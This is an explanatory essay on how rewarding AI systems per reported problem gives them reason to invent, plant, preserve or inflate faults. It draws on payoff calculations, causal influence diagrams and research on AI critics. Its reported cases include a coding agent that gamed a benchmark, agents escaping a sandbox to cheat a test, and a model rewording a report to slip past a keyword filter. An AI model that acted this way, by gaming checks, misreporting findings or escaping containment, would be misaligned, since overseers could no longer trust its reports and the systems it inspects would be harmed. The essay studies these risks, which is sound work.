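# When rewarding an AI for finding problems gives it reason to create them

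## What does it mean to pay an AI for finding problems?

Companies and researchers use AI systems to look for faults such as software bugs, security holes, errors in arguments and harmful behaviour in other AI systems. Some tie the system's reward to the number of faults it reports. This is simple to set up but has an old weakness, because anyone rewarded for each problem may gain when there are more of them.

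A software company might use an AI agent to review code by reading a program, running it and reporting what is wrong. The agent earns one point for every bug report that an engineer accepts. The company also lets it edit the code so that it can fix small faults right away. The agent could earn a point by searching several thousand lines until it finds a programmer's mistake. It could also delete a line that limits the length of a user's input, then report that the program crashes on long inputs. The engineer who tests that report will see a real crash, and the agent will get its point. The engineer would find out who deleted the line only by checking the edit history.

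The agent in this example is the *finder*, the AI system or person that earns a reward for reporting problems. The engineer is the *checker*, who decides whether a reported problem counts. In other settings the checker may be an automatic test or a second AI model. A *per-finding reward* is a training reward or payment that rises with each problem that the finder reports and the checker accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of non-existent problems that the checker accepts as real, matters a great deal. But even with a rate of zero, reporting the bug caused by the deleted line would earn the finder a reward, because the bug exists.

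### Three senses of "paid"

Paying an AI for finding problems can mean rewarding it during training, giving it a goal or score in its instructions, or paying the company that runs it. A different party responds to the incentive in each case.

Training rewards belong to *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. A person or a program scores what the model does, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever earned high scores becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug, with positive reward for bringing it closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The training process responds to the incentive, so the model need not know that a reward exists. Suppose that in a few of many thousand attempts, the code-review agent happens to report a bug it created and earns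 the point. The algorithm then strengthens whatever led to that outcome.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) traces it to misspecification, a mismatch between the reward someone wrote down and what they wanted. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. A coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold, and its program passed every correctness test. But the program did not store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when needed, and nobody had specified that a store must keep what its clients supply. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising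 behaviour in machine learning, many of them cases of reward hacking, and they argue that today's large models still have the problem and can make it worse.

A goal or score in the instructions works differently. An operator might tell a finished model that it will get a point for each confirmed vulnerability and should aim for twenty. The model need not be trained while it works, so the goal affects its behaviour through its reasoning. It plans how to reach the goal, and the plan may include steps that the operator never thought to forbid. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting from $100,000. That instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use and how much it should disclose along the way, and "find twenty vulnerabilities" leaves open at least as much. How hard a model pushes towards a stated score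 presumably depends on its earlier training, so the two senses of "paying" an AI are not fully independent.

A company that runs a finder may also earn money from its reports, by charging clients per vulnerability or collecting bug bounties, the sums that software makers pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The model need not receive any of this money. The company's managers and engineers respond to it when they choose the model, write its instructions, decide how strictly to filter doubtful reports before sending them out, and perhaps set the reward for the next round of training.

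Kolt treats delegation to AI agents as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulties that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. Kolt thinks the conventional solutions (incentive design, monitoring, enforcement) might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A fine for false reports, for instance, falls on the company, and it changes what the model does only if the company responds with different training, different instructions or a stricter filter. Similarly, a company on a flat fee may be running a model that somebody else trained with a per-finding reward.

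### Inventing, planting, preserving and inflating

A finder can collect a per-finding reward without useful searching in at least four ways.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example in software | What the finder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a problem | Reporting a problem that does not exist | The agent reports a memory leak in a function that has none | A checker that accepts the false report |
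| Planting a problem | Causing a real problem in order to report it | The agent deletes an input check and reports the crash that follows | Power to change the code, directly or through someone else |
| Preserving a problem | Leaving a problem or its cause in place so as to report it again later | The agent patches one crash but leaves alone the faulty routine that will cause the next | Some influence over the repair, and a later round of reward |
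| Inflating a problem | Reporting a trivial matter as serious, or splitting one problem into several | The agent files one missing check as five bugs, one for each page it affects | A checker that is lax about severity or about counting |

A model can invent or inflate problems just by misleading the checker, so it needs only a read-only copy of the code. To plant or preserve problems, it needs influence over what it is inspecting. No single precaution therefore covers all four. If the company in the example takes away the agent's right to edit, planting becomes much harder, but the agent can still invent memory leaks. If the company runs every report through a reliable test, invented leaks stop earning points, but a report about the input check the agent deleted still passes because the flaw is real.

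Influence here means what the finder can actually reach, which may be more than its owner meant to allow. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026 agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), got online and broke into systems that were in real use, all to cheat on the test. An agent may need very little influence to preserve a problem. Where engineers tend to follow its advice, it can do so by recommending that they fix the symptom and leave the cause.

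A language model can report a non-existent bug because it hallucinates, even without a reward for finding bugs. Krentsel and colleagues describe hallucination as working from a fabricated requirement or a fabricated assumption about the environment, such as a software interface that does not exist. The checker accepts the resulting false report only if it shares the mistaken assumption or has no test that would expose it. But if acceptance also earns a point in training, training can make such reports more frequent, whatever first caused them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a hypothetical parallel from science, in which a model rewarded for novel findings gets the most reward by falsifying experimental data.

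### Cobras, rats and a cleaning robot

People worried about this kind of incentive long before it could be applied to machines. The usual example is a bounty on cobras in British India. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) retells the legend, in which the government paid for dead cobras in Delhi and people farmed cobras to supply them. When officials found out and ended the scheme, the story goes, the breeders released their worthless snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001.

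The cobra breeding probably did not happen, or at least nobody has shown that it did. Le Breton finds little evidence for it. The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a more detailed search of the archives, found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no prosecution, but it did find records of the rumour. In 1873 a newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people in Madras bred cobras for the reward, but doubted this because wild snakes seemed so plentiful on uncultivated land. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society, answering a question from the government, called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". It thought the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward.

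Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical authority at the India Office, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding them to be profitable. The Friends of Snakes Society gives his opinion extra weight because he was no conservationist and favoured rewards. But favouring rewards also gave him a motive to dismiss an objection to them, so the naturalists' answer and the lack of any recorded case seem to be better evidence.

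In an 1877 resolution, the Government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because doing so would "put a premium on breeding them". Officials named no breeder and cited no investigation; they inferred the conduct from the incentive. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI systems. Claiming that an incentive exists on paper is different from claiming that researchers have seen the behaviour in training, or that someone has seen it in deployment, and each claim needs its own evidence.

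The rat bounty in Hanoi is much better documented. The historian Michael Vann described it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020). In 1902 the French colonial authorities feared that plague would arrive from southern China, and rats had infested the city's new sewers. The city offered a few cents for each rat's tail brought to the police station. Vann found a file of about a hundred identical forms in the colonial archives, giving the number of rats killed from April to July. The counts began at a few hundred a day, often reached between 7,000 and 14,000, passed 20,000 on the highest day and then dwindled to nothing.

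The forms did not explain this, and Vann pieced the story together over two decades of further research in France and Hanoi. After three months, officials had discovered that residents were farming rats, and were cutting off rats' tails and releasing the animals to breed. They also found a network that smuggled rats into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. In the terms used here, farming and smuggling were planting, because they added real rats to Hanoi to collect payment for them. Releasing a live rat without its tail was preserving, because its offspring could earn more payments even though it could not. Planting and preserving both worked because the checker at the police station counted tails, while the city wanted fewer rats.

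The standard example in AI is a cleaning robot, which goes back to a footnote in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). The main text proposes judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The footnote warns that some clever agent will then "bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score. A later edition makes the point in the main text, where the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. That edition also suggests a better measure, one point for each clean square at each time step, and gives the general rule that designers should measure what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave.

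*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the robot into research on AI accidents. Its examples of reward hacking include a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes, which "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". An AI rewarded for reporting bugs has the same kind of incentive. The robot is a thought experiment, so it establishes the incentive only in theory.

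Amodei and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their example, a designer notices that a robot's cleaning success goes along with its use of bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain.

### Why anyone pays per finding

Designers can't easily avoid this weakness by rewarding the result they want, such as a clean floor, a city with few rats, or software with few bugs, because such results are hard to measure. Russell and Norvig observe in their footnote that it is harder to determine how clean the floor is than to weigh the dirt. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about training. A designer may want to know how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend those hours on every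 training example, so designers use signals that are easier to obtain. In software, accepted bug reports are easy to count, but the number of bugs still in a program is extremely hard to measure.

Rewarding a finder for an absence of problems gives it a reason not to look for them. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might simply close its eyes. A code-review agent could do the equivalent by reporting that all is well. A flat fee does not solve this, because the finder earns the same whether it searches for a week or glances at the first page. "No problems found" is also hard to verify, because a checker would have to repeat the search, whereas a report of a particular crash can be tested directly. Without a reward for findings, then, the finder has little reason to put effort into searching.

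Indian records suggest what happens when a reward is too small for the effort and risk of searching. In 1874 Bengal tried a bounty of two annas per cobra, roughly a day's ordinary wage, for dangerous and uncertain work. In the district of Howrah, people had to catch the snakes alive and carry them for several hours to the government station. Most divisions reported no cobras, and a newspaper called the experiment an "almost complete failure", blaming the season as well as the pay. Two years earlier, Madras had offered two annas for any venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873.

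## When does creating a problem pay better than searching for one?

A small calculation can show when a finder gains more by creating problems than by searching for them. The numbers are made up, so the thing to watch is how the results change when one of them does. Suppose the company in the code-review example pays its agent 1,000 points for each accepted report. The agent reviews one program at a time, and one program in ten contains a real problem. A search uses 20 points' worth of computing time and finds the problem, if there is one, half the time. Suppose also that the checker accepts every report of a real problem, and that an agent with nothing to report earns nothing. On average, an honest search then earns 30 points:

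0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 30

### Inventing and inflating

The agent gives up only 1 point to write up a problem that does not exist. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of invented reports, each one earns 0.05 × 1,000 − 1 = 49 points on average, which is more than the agent earns by searching.

An honest search succeeds 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), and so does an invented report. Without costs or penalties, inventing a problem earns more than searching for one whenever the checker accepts false reports more often than honest searches succeed. Even a checker that catches 95% of false reports is too lax for programs in which honest searches rarely succeed.

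The company could deduct 50 points for each rejected report. An invented report would then earn 47.5 fewer points on average (0.95 × 50), leaving 1.5. An honest search would still earn 30, because the checker in this example never rejects a real problem.

The penalty is less effective than comparing one search with one invented report suggests, though, because the agent could invent twenty reports in the computing time that one search takes. Those twenty would earn 980 points without the penalty and 30 with it, the same as the search. An engineer would probably notice an agent that is wrong 19 times out of 20, but the penalty alone does not make searching the better use of the agent's time.

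Now suppose the company fixes most of its bugs, so that only one program in fifty contains a problem. An honest search loses money:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = −10

An invented report still earns 1.5 points, because its payoff does not depend on how many real problems there are. Inventing is again the better choice, as it is whenever fewer than about 4.3% of programs contain a problem. If the rewards and penalties stay the same, the incentive to invent rather than search grows as the system gets safer. Raising the penalty to 52 would make inventing lose points on average too, but searching would still not gain any. The agent would then do best to report "nothing found" without looking, which would be right 98% of the time.

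An agent can also search first and invent a problem only when it finds nothing. With one problem in ten programs and no penalty, this earns about 77 points per program, more than either strategy alone. In a hundred programs, the agent would get 5 real problems and 4.75 invented ones accepted, so almost half of the accepted reports would be false. With one problem in fifty programs, about five in six accepted reports would be false. A company that knows its checker accepts only 5% of invented problems could easily believe that 95% of its accepted reports are real.

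*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a long-lived personal AI agent as an employee who earns bonuses. In the extreme case where nobody checks the agent's claims, any positive bonus makes "success" the best thing to report, whatever happened. Su also shows how much independent checks can help, because their error rates multiply. If the company in the example used two checkers, each with a false acceptance rate of 5%, and paid only when both accepted, it would accept 0.25% of invented reports. An invented report would earn 1.5 points, the same as with the penalty of 50. This works only if the checkers make unrelated mistakes, which seems doubtful for two copies of the same model.

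Some checkers are weak because they test something easier than what the company wants. *CyberChainBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The exploit task is scored from 0 to 1, and an early version gave 0.3 points for code that merely compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts to collect the points. In the patching task, agents blocked the attack by making a function reject every call, which also shut out legitimate users. The designers removed that loophole by requiring past legitimate transactions to keep working. The agents earned credit by exploiting weak tests, though they did not invent flaws.

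Inflating a problem adds to the reward for honest searching. If the agent can split each real problem into three accepted reports, an average search earns 130 points (0.1 × 0.5 × 3,000 − 20), ignoring the small effort of writing the extra reports. An agent that inflates therefore still has a reason to search, but its reports misstate the number or seriousness of problems, so a test of whether a problem exists will not catch them.

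### Planting

Suppose the agent loses 10 points by planting a problem, and the company traces 90% of planted problems back to the agent and gives no reward for them. Planting still earns an average of 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 points, three times as much as an honest search. If the company also deducts 50 points for each planted problem it traces, planting earns an average of 45.

| What the agent does | One program in ten has a problem, no penalty | One in ten, penalty of 50 | One in fifty, penalty of 50 |
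|---|---|---|---|
| Searches honestly | 30 | 30 | −10 |
| Invents a problem | 49 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plants a problem | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When there is one problem in every ten programs, searching is better than planting only if the penalty for planting exceeds about 67 points. When real problems are so rare that searching loses points, the alternative to planting is doing nothing, which is better only if the penalty exceeds 100 points.

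These thresholds depend heavily on how often the company traces the problem. The penalty needed to make searching the better choice is 67 points if the company succeeds 90% of the time, 200 points at 80%, and 920 points at 50%. A penalty that is large enough can therefore become too small after a modest decline in tracing.

A more capable agent would be better at both searching and planting, but the maximum reward for searching is much lower. Even an agent that finds every problem at no cost earns only 100 points per program on average, because nine programs in ten have nothing to find. An agent that plants problems and never gets caught earns 990 points per program.

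Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which scoring an agent on outcomes is safe if it behaves simply or randomly, but leads to catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable. One of their hypothetical examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted. A very capable agent scored on the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then modify the simulator that tests the code. Their main theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so it is weak evidence about any particular code-review agent. But their point that this kind of damage takes some skill does apply to planting problems, because the agent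 has to make a change that passes review and causes a fault it can predict.

### Preserving

To see when preserving a problem pays, compare an agent that reports a root cause once with an agent that reports a new symptom of it in every round of review. The root cause earns 1,000 points. To value the repeated payments, economists use a discount factor, the number by which a payment shrinks for each round the recipient must wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the symptoms are worth

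1,000 + 900 + 810 + … = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000

Reporting the root cause would have to earn ten times as much as reporting a symptom to match this. Even with only two rounds, reporting the symptoms earns 1,900.

The figure of 10,000 assumes that the rounds never end and that nobody else finds the cause. If another reviewer has an even chance of finding it before each new round, the effective discount factor falls to 0.45 and the symptoms are worth about 1,800 points, which is still more than the agent would earn by reporting the cause. When causes and symptoms earn the same points and there is no penalty, preserving the cause earns more whenever the agent expects a later round and gives its points any weight.

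Whether a later round counts for an AI agent depends partly on the software around the model. Su argues that an agent's discount factor, which measures how much future rewards count, is a property of this software and not of the model's weights. The discount factor rises when the agent keeps its memory, account and record of past work, and falls to zero when someone resets the agent. Su recommends continuity because an agent whose future rewards depend on its record has more reason to work hard. But continuity also makes preserving problems more attractive, because an agent that remembers where it left a faulty routine can come back to it.

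### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Designers often lack the numbers needed for the payoff calculation, but they can still draw a *causal influence diagram*, which requires only a list of what affects what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to study what an agent has an incentive to observe and what it has an incentive to control. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its reward (its "utility") and nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow between two nodes means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

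For a code-review agent that can edit the code, two paths lead from the decision to the reward:

- agent's action → whether the problem exists → whether the checker accepts the report → reward
- agent's action → what the report claims → whether the checker accepts the report → reward

Planting uses the path through the existence of the problem. Inventing uses the path through the report.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when it can change its expected reward by way of a particular variable. The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Start from a policy that earns the agent the highest expected reward. Then imagine a different action, but let it change only the variable in question, while everything else follows the original policy. If the expected reward changes, and this holds for every optimal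 policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In symbols, the condition is

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where U is the reward, X_d is the value that the variable X would take if the agent chose action d, and o is what the agent observes before choosing.

Suppose the agent's best policy is to delete an input check and report the resulting crash. If the agent submitted the same report but left the input check alone, the checker would test the report, find no crash and reject it. The expected reward would fall, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the existence of the problem.

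Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. If there is such a path, at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

A designer can therefore remove the incentive by cutting a link. The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It has an incentive to influence users' opinions, because some opinions make clicks easier to get. The proposed fix is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has a reason to choose posts the user would want.

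In the code-review example, the company could take away the agent's right to edit, so that its actions can't create problems in the code. Or it could save a copy of the code before the agent starts and reward only problems found in that copy. The agent could still delete an input check in the live code, but that wouldn't make the saved copy crash, so it would earn no reward. Under both measures, the agent can still affect its reward through what it reports. The company can't simply remove that influence, because an honest agent also earns its reward through its reports.

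The two measures differ in that an agent that cannot edit the code would still earn more if the code had more problems. In the terms of *Agent Incentives*, the existence of a problem has "value of control", but the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that these ideas were separated because the 2019 definition counted things an agent could not feasibly achieve, and so overstated the incentives that shape its behaviour. The distinction is useful, but it relies on the designer knowing what the agent can reach. The agents that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 could affect systems that an evaluator would have left off the diagram. A saved copy makes a failure of the editing restriction matter less, provided the agent cannot alter the copy.

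The path for preserving a problem is longer. The agent's report influences which repair the engineers choose, the repair determines whether the cause survives, and a surviving cause can lead to a reward in a later round. This path is harder to draw because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The diagrams also don't show which of two incentives is stronger. A diagram of the code-review agent would look the same whether the company traced 10% or 90% of planted problems, although that makes a large difference in the payoff model.

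### Five conditions

The payoff model and the diagrams point to five conditions that make creating problems more attractive:

- The finder can influence what it inspects, either directly or through advice that others follow. Planting and preserving both depend on this.
- The checker is weak compared with the difficulty of honest searching. In the original example without penalties, a false acceptance rate of just over 3% is enough to make inventing pay better. With one problem in fifty programs, searching loses money, and anything above 0.1% makes inventing better than staying silent.
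- A false report costs the finder little or nothing. For planting, the equivalent is a small penalty or a small chance of getting caught.
- A correct "nothing found" earns no reward. After a failed search, the finder can then gain only by reporting something anyway.
- The finder can collect repeated rewards for the same underlying cause.

These conditions do not all have to hold at once. Changing the reward rule can address some of them, while others require limits on what the finder can modify.

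### From an incentive to a behaviour

The payoff model describes the best choice for an agent that knows all the payoffs and cares only about its reward. A trained model may be very different. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not normally become what the agent values. On this view, a per-finding reward might get a model into the habit of tracing user input through a program, describing doubtful bugs with confidence, or both.

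Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only if the model tries it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models probably don't learn some kinds of reward hacking that training would have rewarded, because they never explored them. For the same reason, planting problems is probably less likely than inventing them. Suppose the code-review agent accidentally breaks a program in one of every 1,000 attempts, and reports the crash in one of every 100 of those cases. Training would then reward planting about once in 100,000 attempts. Inventing a bug doesn't require this coincidence, since language models already hallucinate bugs.

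A model that understands how it will be scored may not need to discover the strategy by chance. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its output, change what it does. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse.

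In the test, the models could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Since the two copies differed only in the documents, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour, and that they mattered more later in training. It does not show how the released o3 behaves. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not replicate it on Olmo 3, an openly documented model.

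*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should produce this kind of reasoning about reward. Even unlimited training need not produce it, because a model can learn which actions score well without representing the idea of a reward. Reasoning about reward prevails over task-specific habits if it starts with an advantage or improves faster, and more varied training tasks make this more likely. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For a finder trained only on bug reports, the toy model suggests that a narrow habit of overclaiming, which would be enough to produce false reports, is more likely than a general plan to please the checker.

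An incentive written into the instructions has less predictable effects. Su compared two models on 60 tasks over 240 runs and found that motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). But the experiment measured success on tasks with verifiable answers, not willingness to cheat. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that misbehaved in test scenarios after receiving performance targets, without any instruction to falsify data. In one scenario, the model GLM-5.1 had to flag legal risks in contracts, and its report had to pass a keyword filter. To pass, it softened its findings by replacing the forbidden words, and it admitted that the report was "carefully worded to avoid forbidden keywords". A target that rewarded more findings might push a similar agent to overstate them, though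 the scenario did not test that.

Whether a model invents problems also depends on what it has already learned to value. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, still strongly influences how models behave after reinforcement learning. A model with a strong habit of honest reporting might therefore keep it even if inventing problems would earn slightly more reward. How long the habit survives further training would depend on how often dishonest reports turn up, how much more reward they earn, and whether the model values honesty itself or has learned that graders usually reward it. A company that sees only honest reports cannot tell these two motives apart, and a model that has merely learned what graders reward could change its behaviour when a grader rewards invented problems.

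## Do AI critics invent flaws when flaws are what they are scored on?

A *critic* is a model trained to point out flaws in another model's output, such as a program, a proof or an essay. Critics usually can't edit what they review, so they have little chance to plant flaws, but they can report flaws that don't exist or exaggerate real ones. Researchers have seen critics over-report during training when the reward favoured it. It is harder to tell how much of a critic's false reporting comes from the reward, because critics also make ordinary mistakes, and some invent flaws because they were told there are flaws to find.

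### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of a critic's reported flaws that are real. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose an essay contains four factual errors and three critics review it:

| Critic | Flaws reported | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
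| Prolific | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

The last column combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Rewarding recall alone favours the prolific critic, even though 16 of its 20 claims are false, while rewarding precision alone favours the cautious critic, which could score just as well by reporting one obvious error and stopping.

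To measure recall, a researcher has to know what the real flaws are. One way to know is to put them there.

### A bonus for each criticised passage

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. Saunders and colleagues had also trained models directly to write critiques in the closest earlier work, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). McAleese's team used larger models, more realistic tasks and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then rewarded for outputs that the reward model scores highly.

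Most of the training data came from code in ChatGPT's answers that contractors had edited to insert subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Such bugs are *planted test problems*, known problems that the overseer inserts to measure or reward honest searching. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers told them to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks.

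The training reward therefore did not simply rise with each reported bug. The researchers added a per-finding bonus only afterwards, when the trained model was writing its critiques. Their search procedure forced the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, then to quote another, and so on. It sampled four continuations at a time, kept the two best and repeated this for four rounds, which produced 28 candidate critiques for each program. From these it chose the one with the highest value of

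rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's estimate of quality, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is the bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has a quality score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a quality score of 1.7 and four highlights. With a bonus of 0.1, the first critique wins by 2.2 to 2.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the second wins by 2.5 to 2.4, despite its lower quality score.

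The researchers tried four sizes of bonus, producing critiques that averaged two to five highlights. Larger bonuses made the critiques more comprehensive but also led to more nitpicks and reports of nonexistent bugs. The researchers saw this trade-off throughout the project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a particular bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

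Without the search, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT. Its claims were more often right, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on bugs that human reviewers had already found. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to less training compute. So reinforcement learning against a broad rating of quality did not produce a critic that invented more bugs. The bonus changed which critiques the search kept, and this increased the number of spurious claims even though the model stayed the same. Generating many reviews and keeping the longest would probably have a similar effect.

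The contractors who rated the critiques agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. A reward model trained on such ratings therefore gets a clearer signal about catching bugs than about inflating problems. Some of CriticGPT's published sample critiques overstate minor issues. In one, it caught a real security hole in a file-access function, then warned that opening a file in read mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities".

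When contractors were given CriticGPT's critique as a draft, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's but had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The model alone couldn't match this balance at any bonus size. Contractors working alone made the fewest false claims but missed more problems. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors in about 63% of comparisons, and preferred the critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors in about 60%.

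The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT evidently found errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its reports did not substantially lower the rating, so many of the reported problems were presumably minor or imaginary.

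It would help to know whether a critic that reports an imaginary bug could have told that the bug wasn't real. Saunders and colleagues had proposed a related test, comparing the flaws a model can detect with those it can point out to a person. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure detection by training classifiers to recognise sabotaged code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was therefore a poor measure of what a critic could detect, so it would also be a poor way to tell whether a critic was bluffing or had made an honest mistake.

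### Correct verdicts for invented reasons

A critic may also have to give a verdict, such as a mark for a proof. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the critic can give any reasons without changing its reward.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when they trained a verifier, a critic for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the issues it finds and gives the proof a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The original reward was

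R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the experts'. R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it omits a case. If the verifier misses the omission but gives the proof 0 for a division by zero that never happens, it still earns the full reward of 1. Shao and colleagues call this a "critical vulnerability", but it applies only to flawed proofs. If the verifier invented a fatal flaw in a perfect proof and scored it 0, it would earn nothing. The reward was also not per finding, so inventing a second issue would earn nothing extra. Training discouraged false alarms about sound proofs but did not directly push the verifier to give true reasons for rejecting flawed ones.

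The remedy was a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Experts first graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those grades. They then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, the verifier that imagined the division by zero now gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives its analysis 0, even though its score for the proof is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

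Some of this improvement could come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate, because the meta-verifier that graded the final analyses also supplied the training reward. Shao and colleagues show that the original reward allowed the verifier to invent issues, but they do not report how often it did so before or after the change, so we can't tell how much invention that reward caused.

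*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports that, with the same three-factor reward, verifiers hallucinated issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. Ball was testing his own company's method. *CAPE* also describes a filter that discards any issue the meta-verifier doubts. The filter may explain part of the drop, so the drop is weak evidence about what the verifiers learned.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, provide better evidence that correct verdicts often come with wrong reasons. They asked recent models to judge 888 machine-written proofs and compared the answers with detailed expert annotations. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to match the experts', the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on incomplete or mistaken reasons. The test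 did not reward the models for finding flaws, so some faulty explanations would occur even without that incentive.

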